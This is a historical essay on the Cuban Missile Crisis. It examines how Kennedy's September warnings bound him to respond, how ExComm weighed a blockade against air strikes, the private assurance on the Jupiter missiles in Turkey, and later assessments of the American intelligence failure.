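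### "Last month I should have said that we don't care"

Kennedy and his advisers spent much of that evening on air strikes, but they also discussed why they had to act at all. In *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* (Naftali and Zelikow), Bundy asks how the missiles affect the strategic balance, "quite aside from what we've said", which he knows they are "very hard locked on to". McNamara replies that the Joint Chiefs told him the missiles changed it "substantially", but that his own view is "not at all".

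The intelligence agencies had been inconsistent on this point. The Board of National Estimates wrote in a memorandum of 15 August, quoted by the State Department, that installations in Cuba would add little to the weight of a Soviet attack as Soviet strategic strength grew. Five weeks later, it helped draft the judgment that missiles there would give Moscow a considerable military advantage.

Kennedy leaned towards McNamara's view. He said the Soviets already had enough to blow the United States up, and it made little difference whether a missile came from the Soviet Union or from 90 miles away. He then recalled what he had said in September. "Last month I said we weren't going to [allow it]" (the transcript's editors supplied the bracketed words). "Last month I should have said that we don't care." But he had said otherwise, and he thought that if the Soviets went ahead and the United States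 did nothing, "our risks increase".

Kennedy worried that if the Soviets got enough missiles ready to fire, attacking the missiles would become too much of a gamble. Moscow could then go on building up its forces in Cuba and "start getting ready to squeeze us in Berlin". Edwin Martin, the assistant secretary of state for Latin America, thought the psychological effect of having "sat back and let them do it to us" mattered most.

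Kennedy's advisers gave some attention to doing nothing, though nobody present recommended it. Taylor reported that the Joint Chiefs would rather take no military action than attack the missiles alone, since a limited strike would give up surprise and leave the United States open to reprisals. Bundy, who thought that "not taking action changes the world," wanted a paper comparing the world after military action with the world after none.

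After Kennedy left, McNamara went further than he had in the president's presence. He did not think there was a military problem, and had asked himself what the problem was. His answer was Kennedy's promise of 13 September that the United States would act if Cuba had the capacity for offensive action. "This is a domestic political problem," he said. He was talking about how to honour a commitment to the American public ("We said we'd act. Well, how will we act?"), although out of context the remark could be taken to be about the election.

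McNamara suggested searching ships bound for Cuba, watching the island constantly, and threatening the Soviet Union with a full nuclear strike if there was any sign that it was about to launch the missiles. He called this "a little package that meets the action requirement" of the paragraph he had read out. Carter objected that, to the American people, action meant military action. McNamara replied that the package included a blockade. He did not claim that the package was a perfect solution, and it would have left the missiles already in Cuba in place. He was choosing a policy partly by checking it against a sentence Kennedy had said at a news conference.

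### Did Kennedy expect to have to keep the promise?

Theodore Sorensen, the adviser Kennedy asked to help shorten the 4 September statement, later said that Kennedy drew the line at offensive missiles because he did not expect the Soviets to cross it. By Sorensen's account, this let Kennedy look firm to his critics at home without having to do anything.

Kennedy drew the line just beyond what the government had already found, so that he could accept the SA-2s, the missile boats and some 3,500 Soviet technicians while condemning what might come next. Bundy called surface-to-surface missiles "the turning point" and argued that everything delivered so far was defensive. On 5 September Rusk explained Kennedy's statement to ambassadors from 19 Latin American countries. When the Mexican ambassador asked about Soviet intentions, Rusk said that Moscow was probably not prepared to be provocative enough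 to take any of the steps on Kennedy's list.

A promise to act under some condition costs little if the condition never arises. In rough terms:

*expected cost of the promise = chance that the Soviets cross the line × cost of having to act*

With the invented probabilities used earlier, someone who put the chance of missiles at 5 per cent would think the promise less than a third as risky as someone who put it at 17 per cent. The September estimate cannot have misled Kennedy into making the promise, because USIB approved it after he had made both statements. But the agencies had already made a similar forecast in August, and most of his advisers agreed with it.

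The recording of 4 September only partly supports Sorensen's explanation, which fits Bundy and Rusk better than Robert Kennedy. Robert Kennedy said they could all assume that the Soviets would eventually take further steps, and he wanted a warning in order to stop them. McCone had been predicting missiles for weeks. Even Rusk's caution does not quite fit the explanation, since he would have had less reason to worry about Soviet prestige if he had been certain that Moscow had no such plans.

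Kennedy expressed two different regrets on 16 October. First he wished he had said that "we don't care", regretting a promise he would not have made if he had known what was coming, which fits Sorensen's account. Later in the same meeting he wondered whether the mistake was "in not saying some time before this summer" that the United States would act, as someone might if he had meant the warning to deter and thought he had given it too late. In September he may well have wanted the warning both to deter the Soviets, if they were tempted, and to answer Keating, if they were not.

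The warning almost certainly came too late to deter the original decision. Bundy reminded Kennedy that the Soviets had probably made that decision before either statement. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, replied that they had not changed it afterwards. By then, however, the operation was well under way, and to stop it Khrushchev would have had to call back ships or dismantle what he had sent. Kennedy's words could therefore do little to prevent the deployment, but they still obliged him to respond once he discovered it.

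### A reason to act that may not be a good one

Kennedy's promise obliged him to respond, but the response was not necessarily wise. If McNamara was right that the missiles did not change the strategic balance, Kennedy was considering steps that could lead to nuclear war largely because he had promised to act. If he had announced in September that weapons in Cuba made no difference to a country already within range of Soviet missiles, he might have been able to accept them in October at much less risk. On that view, Bundy's first reaction on 4 September would have been a defensible policy.

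This objection has force, but it depends on McNamara's view of the missiles. Taylor thought they could become an important reinforcement to Soviet striking power. Kennedy's fear about Berlin did not depend entirely on his promise, since a large force in Cuba would have made any later American attack more dangerous whatever he had said. He would have had some reason to respond even without the September statements, but once he had made them he could no longer quietly decide that the reason was not good enough.

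Kennedy's warnings obliged him to respond, but they did less harm than they might have because they were vague about what the response would be. Rostow had wanted to threaten a direct military riposte, and the State Department had drafted a warning of immediate and perhaps forceful action. If Kennedy had used either phrase, McNamara would have found it much harder to argue that a blockade kept the promise, and the pressure for an air strike would have been greater.

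Kennedy also had some time, as long as the public did not know. Martin warned him on 16 October that once he announced the discovery, he would have to move immediately. He had promised in September to notify the country, so he could not keep the secret forever, and it could have leaked any day. He kept it for six days, until the 22nd. In *President Kennedy's address to the nation about the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Kennedy, 1962), he said he had received the first hard information at nine o'clock the previous Tuesday morning.

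## What could ExComm decide, and how did it reach a decision?

Kennedy spent the six days before his speech choosing a response with a small group of advisers, which became famous as ExComm, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council. ExComm could only advise, and it did not formally exist until after Kennedy had chosen the quarantine. That December, however, The Saturday Evening Post (1962) described the advisers as the nine men who had made the "live-or-die decisions" of the crisis and would make such decisions in future.

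### An advisory committee

Kennedy created ExComm on 22 October, in *National Security Action Memorandum 196*, for the "effective conduct of the operations of the Executive Branch in the current crisis" (Kennedy, 1962). He would chair it, and it would meet in the Cabinet Room at ten every morning, starting the next day.

The twelve other regular members were Vice President Lyndon Johnson; Rusk and his under secretary, George Ball; McNamara and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric; Dillon, the treasury secretary; Robert Kennedy; McCone; General Taylor; Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow; Sorensen; and Bundy. Another 59 people eventually had clearance to attend, according to Plotkin, an archivist at the Kennedy Library.

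The order did not give the members a vote or let them act without the President. Congress had likewise set up the National Security Council itself in 1947 to advise presidents. Bundy, who transcribed some of the secret recordings in the 1980s, wrote in a note to *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987) that advisers could clarify and assess the possibilities, but "the decisions must be those of one man". He was defending Kennedy's record, but the order supports his view.

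Kennedy did not much like standing committees. As a senator he had backed criticism of Eisenhower's National Security Council for having too many of them, and as president he preferred to consult individuals. On the morning of 16 October he told Bundy which officials he wanted to see. The group included most of the later ExComm members and met informally for the rest of the week.

### The choices on 16 October

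Kennedy first thought of using force. After lunch on the 16th he showed the photographs to Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, and said he supposed the alternatives were "to go in by air and wipe them out" or to make the weapons unusable in some other way. Stevenson urged him not to consider an air strike until they had explored a peaceful solution.

That evening McNamara described three courses of action, which he and Gilpatric had outlined in the 40 minutes before the meeting (Naftali and Zelikow print the discussion). The first, a political course, was to approach Khrushchev, Castro and the allies openly. McNamara expected it to fail and thought it would almost rule out using force later, because by then the missiles might be ready to fire.

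State Department officials had worked out one version of this approach. They would warn Castro in a secret oral message that Moscow was endangering his regime and might abandon him in exchange for concessions in Berlin, and they would give him 24 hours to respond. Rusk put the chance that Castro would break with the Soviets at perhaps one in a hundred, and admitted that the message would give Castro time to move anti-aircraft guns to the missile sites.

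McNamara's second course was the blockade with constant surveillance that he later offered as a way to keep Kennedy's September promise. The third was military action, ranging from a few bombing runs to an invasion. From Saturday 20 October, the air force could carry out an attack limited to the known missile sites at 24 hours' notice. The Joint Chiefs opposed such a limited attack. Taylor wanted to spend two or three days taking photographs and then, if the targets really threatened the United States, to "take it right out with one hard crack". He expected the bombing to last about five days, during which Kennedy could decide whether to invade.

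The Chiefs assumed that the Soviet Union would not start a nuclear war over Cuba, so they favoured an attack whether or not the missiles were operational. McNamara disagreed. He had said that morning that an air strike must come before the missiles were ready, because nobody could promise to destroy them all before the crews launched any.

### A divided group

For the next three days Kennedy kept up his public schedule so that reporters would not notice anything unusual. He campaigned in Connecticut on the 17th. On the morning of the 18th he attended an awards ceremony and a cabinet meeting on the 1964 budget, then rejoined the missile discussion at eleven.

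The advisers kept working while Kennedy was away. At about this time McCone drew up a list of options, which the State Department has printed. One was a blockade without warning or a declaration of war, for which Kennedy would rely on resolutions Congress had already passed. McCone also noted that one of the military options would probably escalate into invasion and occupation, though the other advisers had not agreed on this.

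The joint evaluation of the 18th, which counted some of the missiles as operational, sharpened the advisers' disagreement. McNamara's reasoning from two days earlier implied that it was already too late for a safe air strike. The Chiefs could reply that the missiles would become more dangerous with every day of waiting.

The group met again on the 19th without the President. Rusk began by asking his deputy under secretary, Alexis Johnson, whether he was ready to present a programme. Johnson said he was not (Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962)), but by the next day there were two programmes.

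### The meeting of 20 October

Kennedy made his choice on the afternoon of Saturday 20 October, at a formal meeting of the National Security Council that lasted two hours and 40 minutes. Nobody taped it, so the main record is the minutes (National Security Council, 1962). Cline and Lundahl spent the first 20 minutes on the photographs and reported that 16 SS-4 missiles were operational. Kennedy concluded that there was now something in Cuba to destroy, and that the Soviets would find it hard to rebuild.

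McNamara then told Kennedy that his advisers disagreed and had drafted alternative plans. Military planners were preparing for all of them so that Kennedy could act quickly whichever he chose. He read a draft speech by Sorensen announcing a blockade, and later a paper from Bundy proposing an air strike.

McNamara argued for the blockade but acknowledged its drawbacks. It would take a long time to get rid of the missiles, would cause serious political trouble at home, and might make the United States look weaker. He also thought the Soviets would not remove the missiles unless they got something in return, perhaps the withdrawal of American missiles from Turkey and Italy. Its advantages were that it would cause the least trouble with allies and avoid a sudden attack that might provoke the Soviets into a wider war.

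The blockade depended on the Soviets not fighting their way through it. McNamara cited a Special National Intelligence Estimate, dated that same day, in which the intelligence agencies predicted that they would not. Kennedy was relying on the same agencies that had misjudged Soviet caution a month earlier, but he would find out within days, as Soviet ships approached the blockade line, whether they were right this time.

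Taylor argued that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles, because the Soviets would soon camouflage them. McNamara replied that an air strike would destroy two-thirds of them at best. That would leave five or six of the 16 missiles then thought operational, and crews might still fire them. McNamara expected the Chiefs' plan of 800 sorties to kill several thousand Russians and probably lead to an invasion. He doubted that Moscow would accept this without a major response, and feared that the United States would then lose control of events.

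Several advisers wanted to combine a blockade with a possible air strike. McCone and Dillon favoured a blockade with an ultimatum that the United States would bomb the missiles unless the Soviets dismantled them within 72 hours. Robert Kennedy had just listed both men among the supporters of the air strike, "with minor variations". He too proposed a combination, with a blockade first and an air strike if work on the sites continued, to avoid the appearance of another Pearl Harbor.

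| Option | What it assumed | Who favoured it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy before any force | Khrushchev or Castro might give way to persuasion | Stevenson on 16 October | The missiles would be ready before the talks ended |
| Blockade, then negotiation | Soviet ships would not fight their way through | McNamara, Rusk, Sorensen; Stevenson by 20 October | It would not remove missiles already in Cuba |
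| Blockade, then an air strike if necessary | The missiles could wait a few more days | Robert Kennedy, McCone, Dillon, Thompson | Khrushchev might commit himself fully to defending Castro |
| Air strike on missiles and aircraft | The Soviet response would be tolerable | Taylor, the Joint Chiefs, Bundy | Some missiles would survive, and Moscow might retaliate |
| Air strike on the missiles alone | A smaller attack would do less political damage | Kennedy, if he had to bomb at all | Soviet aircraft in Cuba would survive |
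| Invasion | American forces could occupy Cuba without a wider war | Robert Kennedy on 16 October | It carried the greatest risk of escalation |

As on the 16th, nobody defended simply living with the missiles.

### Why Kennedy chose the quarantine

Kennedy accepted much of Taylor's case. He agreed that the threat grew worse each day, and said Cuba might have some 50 operational missiles by mid-December. He also thought they might look back and wish they had acted earlier. But he expected the Soviets to answer an air strike with something serious, such as a blockade of Berlin.

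Kennedy thought the Soviets might blockade Berlin in response to an American blockade too, so the risk to Berlin was not enough to decide between the plans. The advantage of a blockade was that he could try it first and still bomb the missile sites later. If he began it on Sunday, he would know by Monday or Tuesday whether the Soviets had stopped work on the sites. If he bombed first, he could not find out whether a blockade would have been enough. Rusk called an air strike "chapter two", and said that a sudden one had no support in law or morality.

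Because bombing remained possible, advisers who wanted it could accept the blockade as a first step. Kennedy said he was ready to go ahead with both the blockade and the preparations for an air strike early the following week. The Chiefs never came to support the blockade, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis and the Trollope Ploy Myth*, an article by the historian Sheldon Stern for History News Network. Kennedy did not need their agreement because he was not deciding by vote.

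Kennedy also overruled some of his advisers on several details. Taylor wanted any air strike to hit the bombers and fighters as well as the missiles, but Kennedy ordered plans for a strike on the missiles alone. Stevenson suggested offering to leave the American base at Guantánamo and withdraw the missiles from Turkey. Kennedy sharply rejected giving up Guantánamo because he thought it would make the United States look frightened. He was willing to discuss Turkey, but only later.

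Ball wanted the blockade to cover oil. Rusk objected that this would look like an attempt to bring down Castro, when the stated aim was to remove the missiles, and Kennedy postponed the decision. Rusk also suggested calling the blockade a "quarantine".

The next day McNamara told Kennedy that the first landing forces could invade Cuba within seven days of the start of an air attack, and that troops would begin moving when Kennedy gave his speech (Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*). Kennedy had chosen a first step but had not yet decided how far to go.

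### From a decision to orders

Kennedy announced the quarantine on the evening of 22 October, but the navy needed exact orders. He gave them the next day in Proclamation 3504, *Interdiction of the Delivery of Offensive Weapons to Cuba* (Kennedy, 1962). He repeated the legal basis from his speech and added a recommendation that the Organization of American States had adopted that day.

The quarantine would begin at 2 p.m. Greenwich time on 24 October. Kennedy listed the forbidden cargo: surface-to-surface missiles, bombers, bombs, air-to-surface rockets and guided missiles, their warheads, and supporting equipment. He made McNamara responsible for enforcement and let him add to the list. Kennedy included bombers even though he had said on the 20th that he could live with them. The dispute over the Il-28 bombers already in Cuba kept the quarantine in place until 20 November.

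The navy could order any ship heading for Cuba to stop and submit to a search. If officers believed a ship was carrying forbidden cargo, they should where possible send it to another destination of its choice, and seize it only if it refused. They could use force only in self-defence, or against a ship that disobeyed after they had made reasonable efforts to communicate with it, and in either case no more than necessary.

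ExComm reviewed the text at its second meeting, at six o'clock on 23 October, and revised it slightly before Kennedy signed it. According to the JFK Library's *Record of Action of the Second Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), Kennedy also asked McNamara to re-examine how the navy would stop and engage ships. ExComm confirmed a subcommittee under Paul Nitze of the Defense Department to prepare for trouble in Berlin, and another under Walt Rostow for longer-term planning.

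### How the meetings worked

The State Department's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 26* (1962) describes a typical morning. McCone opened, as usual, with the intelligence briefing. McNamara reported on the quarantine, and the group agreed to release information about the boarding of the ship *Marucla*. Kennedy authorised daytime reconnaissance and postponed a decision on night flights. He asked for a public statement that work on the sites was continuing. Rusk was to oversee the drafting that day of instructions for Stevenson, who was about to negotiate at the United Nations.

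In September, requests for U-2 flights had gone through several committees. At ExComm, Kennedy met directly with the heads of the CIA, the State Department and the Defense Department. If he wanted a flight, McNamara could arrange it, and McCone could report the results to the group the next morning.

The arrangement was practical, but it took up much of the day for the president and most of his senior officials. They could keep that up for two weeks during a single crisis. In September the same people had been busy with Berlin and an election, and had dealt with Cuba in between.

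### Khrushchev's two letters

On Friday 26 October, a long private letter arrived from Khrushchev. He suggested that if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, his military specialists would no longer need to be there. Welch and Blight (1987), in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, describe the offer as encouraging but vague. The same day, Alexander Fomin, an official at the Soviet embassy, gave a clearer version to an American journalist, John Scali. The Soviets would remove the weapons, and in return the United States would lift the quarantine and promise not to invade.

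The second letter came the next morning, while ExComm was meeting. Kennedy read aloud from a news report that Khrushchev would withdraw his missiles if the Americans withdrew theirs from Turkey. "That wasn't in the letter we received, was it?" he asked. Some of the group at first thought the report must be a mistake, but Khrushchev had publicly made a new and tougher demand.

The missiles were 15 Jupiters, early intermediate-range ballistic missiles deployed in Turkey under a NATO decision. Turkey owned them, and the United States kept the warheads. Kennedy said his government had tried to remove them the year before because they were not militarily useful. He said the exchange would look like a very fair trade to "any man at the United Nations or any other rational man".

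Almost all of Kennedy's advisers disagreed. Bundy wanted to answer Friday's letter and ignore the new demand. If Washington traded the Jupiters under pressure, he argued, all of NATO would think it was "trying to sell our allies for our interests". He called this view irrational but "a terribly powerful fact". Nitze relayed a warning from the American ambassador in Turkey that the idea was "absolutely anathema" there.

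Kennedy was thinking about what would happen if he refused the trade. He expected to have to attack Cuba within days if work on the missiles continued. The Soviets might then seize Berlin or strike Turkey, and the allies would say he should have accepted. "We all know how quickly everybody's courage goes when the blood starts to flow," he said. He complained that NATO governments were rejecting a trade without knowing that the alternative might be war.

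He first answered by asking for time. He had the group draft a message to U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations. It said the United States would discuss other issues after consulting NATO, once work on the bases had stopped and the missiles were inoperable.

McNamara suggested disarming the Jupiters before attacking Cuba, so that Moscow would have less reason to attack Turkey. Missiles on Polaris submarines would cover the same targets. Kennedy pointed out that if they took the Jupiters out, they would get the trade the Soviets had offered. Bundy insisted that removing the missiles to protect Turkey was politically quite different from trading them away.

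### The U-2 and the reply

Soviet forces in Cuba shot down a U-2 that day and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The discussion had been urgent even before the news reached the Cabinet Room. Taylor had reported that other reconnaissance aircraft had come under fire, and McNamara thought this ruled out a limited air strike. In his view, the United States would now also have to attack the anti-aircraft sites and fighter airfields to protect its aircraft, and be ready to follow with an invasion.

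Thompson did most to change the discussion. When Kennedy said the United States would have to take its weapons out of Turkey, Thompson disagreed. Khrushchev had already offered to settle for a promise not to invade Cuba, and Thompson thought he cared about being able to say, "I saved Cuba, I stopped an invasion". Robert Kennedy, Bundy and Sorensen took up the argument, and the President eventually agreed to accept the terms of Friday's letter and leave the Jupiters out of his written reply.

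This became known as the Trollope ploy, after the novelist Anthony Trollope, whose heroines tended to treat an ambiguous gesture as a marriage proposal. Robert Kennedy's 1969 memoir, *Thirteen Days*, presents the idea as largely his own. Stern calls the story a myth because it leaves out what the President did next. Blight, who edited the transcript, also concludes that the President never quite believed Khrushchev would settle for the promise alone.

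### The private assurance on the Jupiters

After the afternoon meeting Kennedy took a few advisers into his office. His brother Robert was about to deliver the reply to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Rusk suggested that Robert also tell Dobrynin orally that there could be no public deal over Turkey, but that the President was determined to remove the Jupiters and would do so once the crisis was over.

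In accounts collected by the National Security Archive, the participants later disagreed about who was in the room. Bundy listed nine people, Sorensen referred to six and Rusk named five. If Bundy was right, the regular ExComm members missing were Johnson, Dillon, McCone and Taylor. Dillon, McCone and Taylor had all argued on 20 October for an air strike or an ultimatum. By Rusk's account, most of the committee was missing. Bundy wrote that those present agreed "without hesitation" to tell nobody else, partly because some of their closest colleagues might think they were betraying an ally.

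Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin at the Justice Department at 7.45 that evening. They had used this private channel earlier in the week. On the 23rd Kennedy had told Dobrynin that he was not there on the President's instructions, although his report to his brother shows he was making points the President had suggested (*Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy*, 1962).

This time Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin about the U-2 and warned that if the Soviets did not remove the bases, the United States would. He asked for an answer the next day. Dobrynin asked about Turkey. That night Dobrynin cabled Moscow that the President saw no insurmountable difficulty but needed four or five months and could say nothing in public, and that only two or three people in Washington knew besides the Kennedy brothers.

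The American versions were more guarded. In Robert Kennedy's *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), dated 30 October, he wrote that he had refused any "quid pro quo". A further sentence is crossed out by hand. In it he mentioned "four or five months" and said he was sure such matters could be resolved satisfactorily. In *Thirteen Days* he said only that the missiles would be gone within a short time. Sorensen, who edited the book after Robert Kennedy's death, admitted in 1989 that the diaries behind it were "very explicit" that the Jupiters were part of the deal, and that he had cut this.

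Dobrynin's cable is the most convincing account. He wrote it the same night, and the period he reported matches the sentence somebody crossed out of the American memorandum. Rusk later called the assurance mere information about something that would happen anyway. But Stern writes that President Kennedy had not ordered the missiles out before the crisis, and one Jupiter site was due to pass to Turkish control that month. The historian Barton Bernstein calls the assurance a "hedged promise" (Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*), a term that covers both the commitment and Robert Kennedy's careful wording.

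ExComm met again at nine. McNamara got approval to call up 24 air reserve squadrons, with 14,000 men. The group then discussed what to tell NATO about Turkey, and had a message from the alliance's commander about the difficulties of a trade. Robert Kennedy had just given Dobrynin an assurance about Turkey, so some of the people in the room were advising the president on a question he had already decided. The State Department's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* (1962) does not mention the assurance.

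Khrushchev accepted the American terms the next morning. Within hours Kennedy telephoned his three living predecessors and let them believe that the only concession was the promise not to invade. On 29 October Dobrynin brought Robert Kennedy a letter from Khrushchev that mentioned the exchange. Robert Kennedy returned it the next day, explaining that such a document could harm his political career if it became public. He nevertheless confirmed the "understanding" on Turkey, according to *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1962).

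### Janis's praise and the tapes

The psychologist Irving Janis made ExComm a textbook example of good group judgement. In the early 1970s he developed the theory of groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop examining their choices critically. One of his main examples was the Bay of Pigs. For contrast he used two cases that had turned out well, the Marshall Plan and the missile crisis (Esser, 1998, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*).

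Janis thought that groups affected by groupthink dismiss information that does not fit their views and fail to plan for setbacks, according to a summary by Western Oregon University. The minutes of 20 October support his view that ExComm did better. Its members had drafted rival plans, McNamara listed the weaknesses of his own, and the military was preparing for more than one outcome. But Janis chose his examples knowing how they had ended, so the missile crisis can illustrate his theory without showing that a good method produced the good result.

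He was also writing while the tapes were still secret and Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days* was the best-known account by a participant. Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, was the first person outside ExComm to hear all the recordings. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, he calls the book a largely fictional account of the meetings. Kennedy presented himself as an early supporter of the blockade, but on the first day he argued that bombing was too weak and wanted an invasion. He suggested staging an incident to justify one: "sink the Maine again or something". Stern had worked for Kennedy's 1968 presidential campaign, so he had no obvious reason to want this conclusion.

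American Diplomacy's *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) found that the memoir's heroic picture of its author still appeared in much of the literature nearly four decades later.

Stern overstates his case in places. He writes that Robert Kennedy accepted the blockade only after the President announced it publicly. According to the minutes of the 20 October meeting, Robert Kennedy said two days before the announcement that "we should first institute the blockade", although he also called this the last chance to destroy Castro. Stern also disputes that McNamara became the blockade's strongest advocate, but McNamara presented the case for it at that meeting. The tapes cannot settle either point, because the President made no recordings that day. The minutes are only a summary, but an official wrote them at the time, and they support the memoir on these two points.

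Stern and Janis largely agree on the tone of the meetings. In History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 1)*, Stern describes the meetings as calm and "remarkably egalitarian", and says advisers contradicted Kennedy freely and sometimes rudely. Bundy heard no voice raised in anger on the tapes of 27 October.

The events of 27 October are a harder problem for Janis. If the trade was a reasonable way to avoid war, nearly everyone in the group was wrong except Kennedy, its chairman. He could hold out against his advisers because he did not need their consent. A president who shared their view, or who had promised to follow the majority, might have refused to offer anything on Turkey.

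The advisers still improved the result. Thompson persuaded Kennedy to try Khrushchev's first offer, and Rusk found a way to give up the Jupiters without a public bargain. At this stage nobody in the room was enthusiastic about attacking Cuba, and they disagreed mainly about whether refusing the trade would do more damage than accepting it. Blight warns against seeing Kennedy as a peace-loving president surrounded by men who wanted war.

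### People outside the room

No member of Congress belonged to ExComm. Kennedy told congressional leaders about the missiles on 22 October, shortly before his speech. By then he had already chosen the quarantine and the navy was preparing to enforce it, so the leaders could object but had no part in the choice.

The allies also learned late. Rusk asked for the quarantine to wait until Monday the 22nd to allow time to consult them, but by then little was left to discuss except whether they would support it. Early consultation would have made a leak more likely, and Kennedy needed secrecy to keep his options open. As a result, governments within range of Soviet retaliation had no say in a decision that might provoke it.

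Turkey had the most direct interest on 27 October. It owned the Jupiters, and Kennedy expected the Soviets to attack Turkey if he attacked Cuba. That morning he asked how far talks with the Turkish government had got. "We've not actually talked to the Turks," Rusk told him. The administration still had not talked to them when Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin that evening.

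## Did the system work, or was it lucky?

After Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, Kennedy told his officials not to claim a victory. Investigators soon asked why the government had not found the missiles until the middle of October. If it found them in time because it handled warnings well, others can learn from what it did. But if it was lucky, anyone who copies it could repeat its weaknesses and be less lucky.

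### What the official reviews blamed

The CIA's inspector general examined how the agency had handled reports from Cuba. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, was harsher in its report of 4 February 1963, which Absher quotes at length. The Board found that the United States had too few agents in Cuba and had not made full use of the U-2 in September and October. But it thought the most serious flaw might well be how analysts had handled the clues they did have. It attached 35 examples of these clues, from refugees, agents and friendly diplomats, and attributed the "near-total intelligence surprise" in large part to "a malfunction of the analytic process".

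The Board found that the CIA and others had believed they must keep U-2s away from the SA-2 sites, but it was "unable to establish the existence of a policy" requiring this. Rusk and Bundy had put nothing in writing. Absher complains that readers of the report would blame the CIA for the lack of flights, even though Rusk and Bundy had opposed them and McCone had kept asking for more.

McCone replied on 28 February. He accepted some of the criticism, pointed out that the State Department had also got the September estimate wrong, and said that officials had to weigh "serious considerations" before flying over another country's territory. That was generous, since he had fought the limits on those flights for weeks. On 7 March, Bundy sent both papers to be filed, calling them "explosive documents". According to a Board document dated 11 March, McCone thought that he and the CIA's four other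 most senior people would have to resign unless the report was changed. Absher found no sign that the Board changed it, and none of the five resigned.

John Stennis's Senate subcommittee on military preparedness also focused on the analysts. It said they had made a "substantial" error through their "philosophical conviction" that putting strategic missiles in Cuba would be incompatible with Soviet policy. Stennis and the Board were right to fault the estimate. But neither explained why no U-2 had flown over western Cuba for more than five weeks, and Coffey thinks the reports and hearings never fully established the reason.

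### Noise, organisation and a decision "in time"

Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, had written a well-known book on the failure to foresee Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. In 1965 she compared that failure with the missile crisis in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. The CIA reprinted the essay for its trainees in *National Intelligence Estimates* (1967). She used "signal" to mean any clue that pointed to what the enemy was about to do, and "noise" to mean the irrelevant or contradictory clues around it. She argued that Washington had plenty of information in both cases, but that the signals became obvious only afterwards, when people had forgotten the noise.

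The Cuban case closely parallels Pearl Harbor. In the week before the Japanese attack, the American commander at Pearl Harbor checked seven reports of Japanese submarines, all false, and analysts in 1962 checked one false missile report after another. Information also moved slowly in both cases. Americans took up to 54 days to translate an intercepted Japanese message, and 33 days passed between a Cuban exile's first sighting and the photographs of 14 October.

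Wohlstetter also showed how analysts could explain away a clue without getting any fact wrong. Some Soviet ships had unusually large hatches and rode high in the water, as they would if they carried something bulky but light, such as missiles. The ships had been built to carry timber, and American shipping experts apparently concluded that the Soviets were using them because they were the easiest to spare. This explanation was reasonable, and it let the experts keep believing that no missiles were coming.

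She judged the outcome in Cuba a success, and "at the very worst" a narrow escape. Unlike the commanders at Pearl Harbor, Kennedy could send an aircraft to find out whether the warnings were true. He could also respond in small steps, beginning with the quarantine, partly because officials had already planned such steps for Berlin. She thought that he would have hesitated longer if his only choices had been drastic.

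Her account explains the September estimate well but the photo gap less well. Nobody had taken photographs of San Cristóbal in late September, so analysts had none to misread.

The political scientist Amy Zegart argues that the crisis was an intelligence failure rooted in organisation. The secrecy rules that kept the San Cristóbal analysts and the Special Group apart support this view. The advisory board also found that CIA analysts had misunderstood an order to check with NPIC any report that photographs might confirm. They thought it barred them from publishing anything NPIC could not verify. Even an analyst who had guessed correctly about Khrushchev would have been bound by that reading of the order. But organisation does not fully explain the limits on flights, which Rusk and Bundy chose deliberately and for defensible reasons.

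In a 1988 book that Holland quotes, Bundy wrote that "the decision to look harder was made in time". He admitted that it would have come sooner if he and his colleagues had listened more closely to McCone. Bundy was judging a delay he had helped to cause, but Holland says every participant who wrote a memoir agreed that the system had worked, as did most scholars. Fred Greene, in another essay in the CIA volume, adds that without photographs, even good evidence from late September would not have persuaded foreign governments.

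Holland also calls the intelligence agencies' performance a success, but only "by a narrow margin". War on the Rocks calls it a "near-failure", because Khrushchev decided in May to send the missiles and American intelligence missed the operation for almost six months. These writers agree on most of the facts and differ mainly over how close the government came to finding the missiles too late.

### Would a week or two have mattered?

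Raymond Garthoff, who assessed the missiles for the State Department during the crisis and later became a historian of it, thought the photo gap made little difference. He wrote that discovering the missiles by U-2 a week or two earlier in October "would not have changed the situation" that Kennedy and his advisers faced. He considered the CIA's mistaken estimates the more serious shortcoming.

Holland thinks Garthoff asked the wrong question, and asks instead what would have happened if the missiles had been found a week to ten days later. American intelligence would then have judged some of them ready to launch as soon as it found them, and Kennedy might have found it harder to hold back from an attack. Kennedy learned of the missiles 21 days before the elections. A ten-day delay would have left him 11 days, and Holland thinks he might have had to settle for worse terms, such as openly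 trading the American missiles in Turkey.

The two arguments are compatible. Kennedy might have gained little from finding the missiles at the beginning of October, but he could have been in a much worse position if they had been found only at the end of the month. If so, the U-2 found them not long before delay became much more dangerous.

Holland's point about readiness is weaker than it looks, because Kennedy chose the quarantine even after hearing that 16 missiles were already operational. In 1992 William Studeman, then the CIA's deputy director, said that Kennedy had had time to weigh his options because intelligence showed that the missiles were not yet ready (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Misjudged Cuba Buildup, Memos Say*). That was true only until the joint evaluation of 18 October. For the rest of the week Kennedy had time because the public and the Soviets did not know he had found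 the missiles. Robert Kennedy thought that if the president and his advisers had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a much riskier course.

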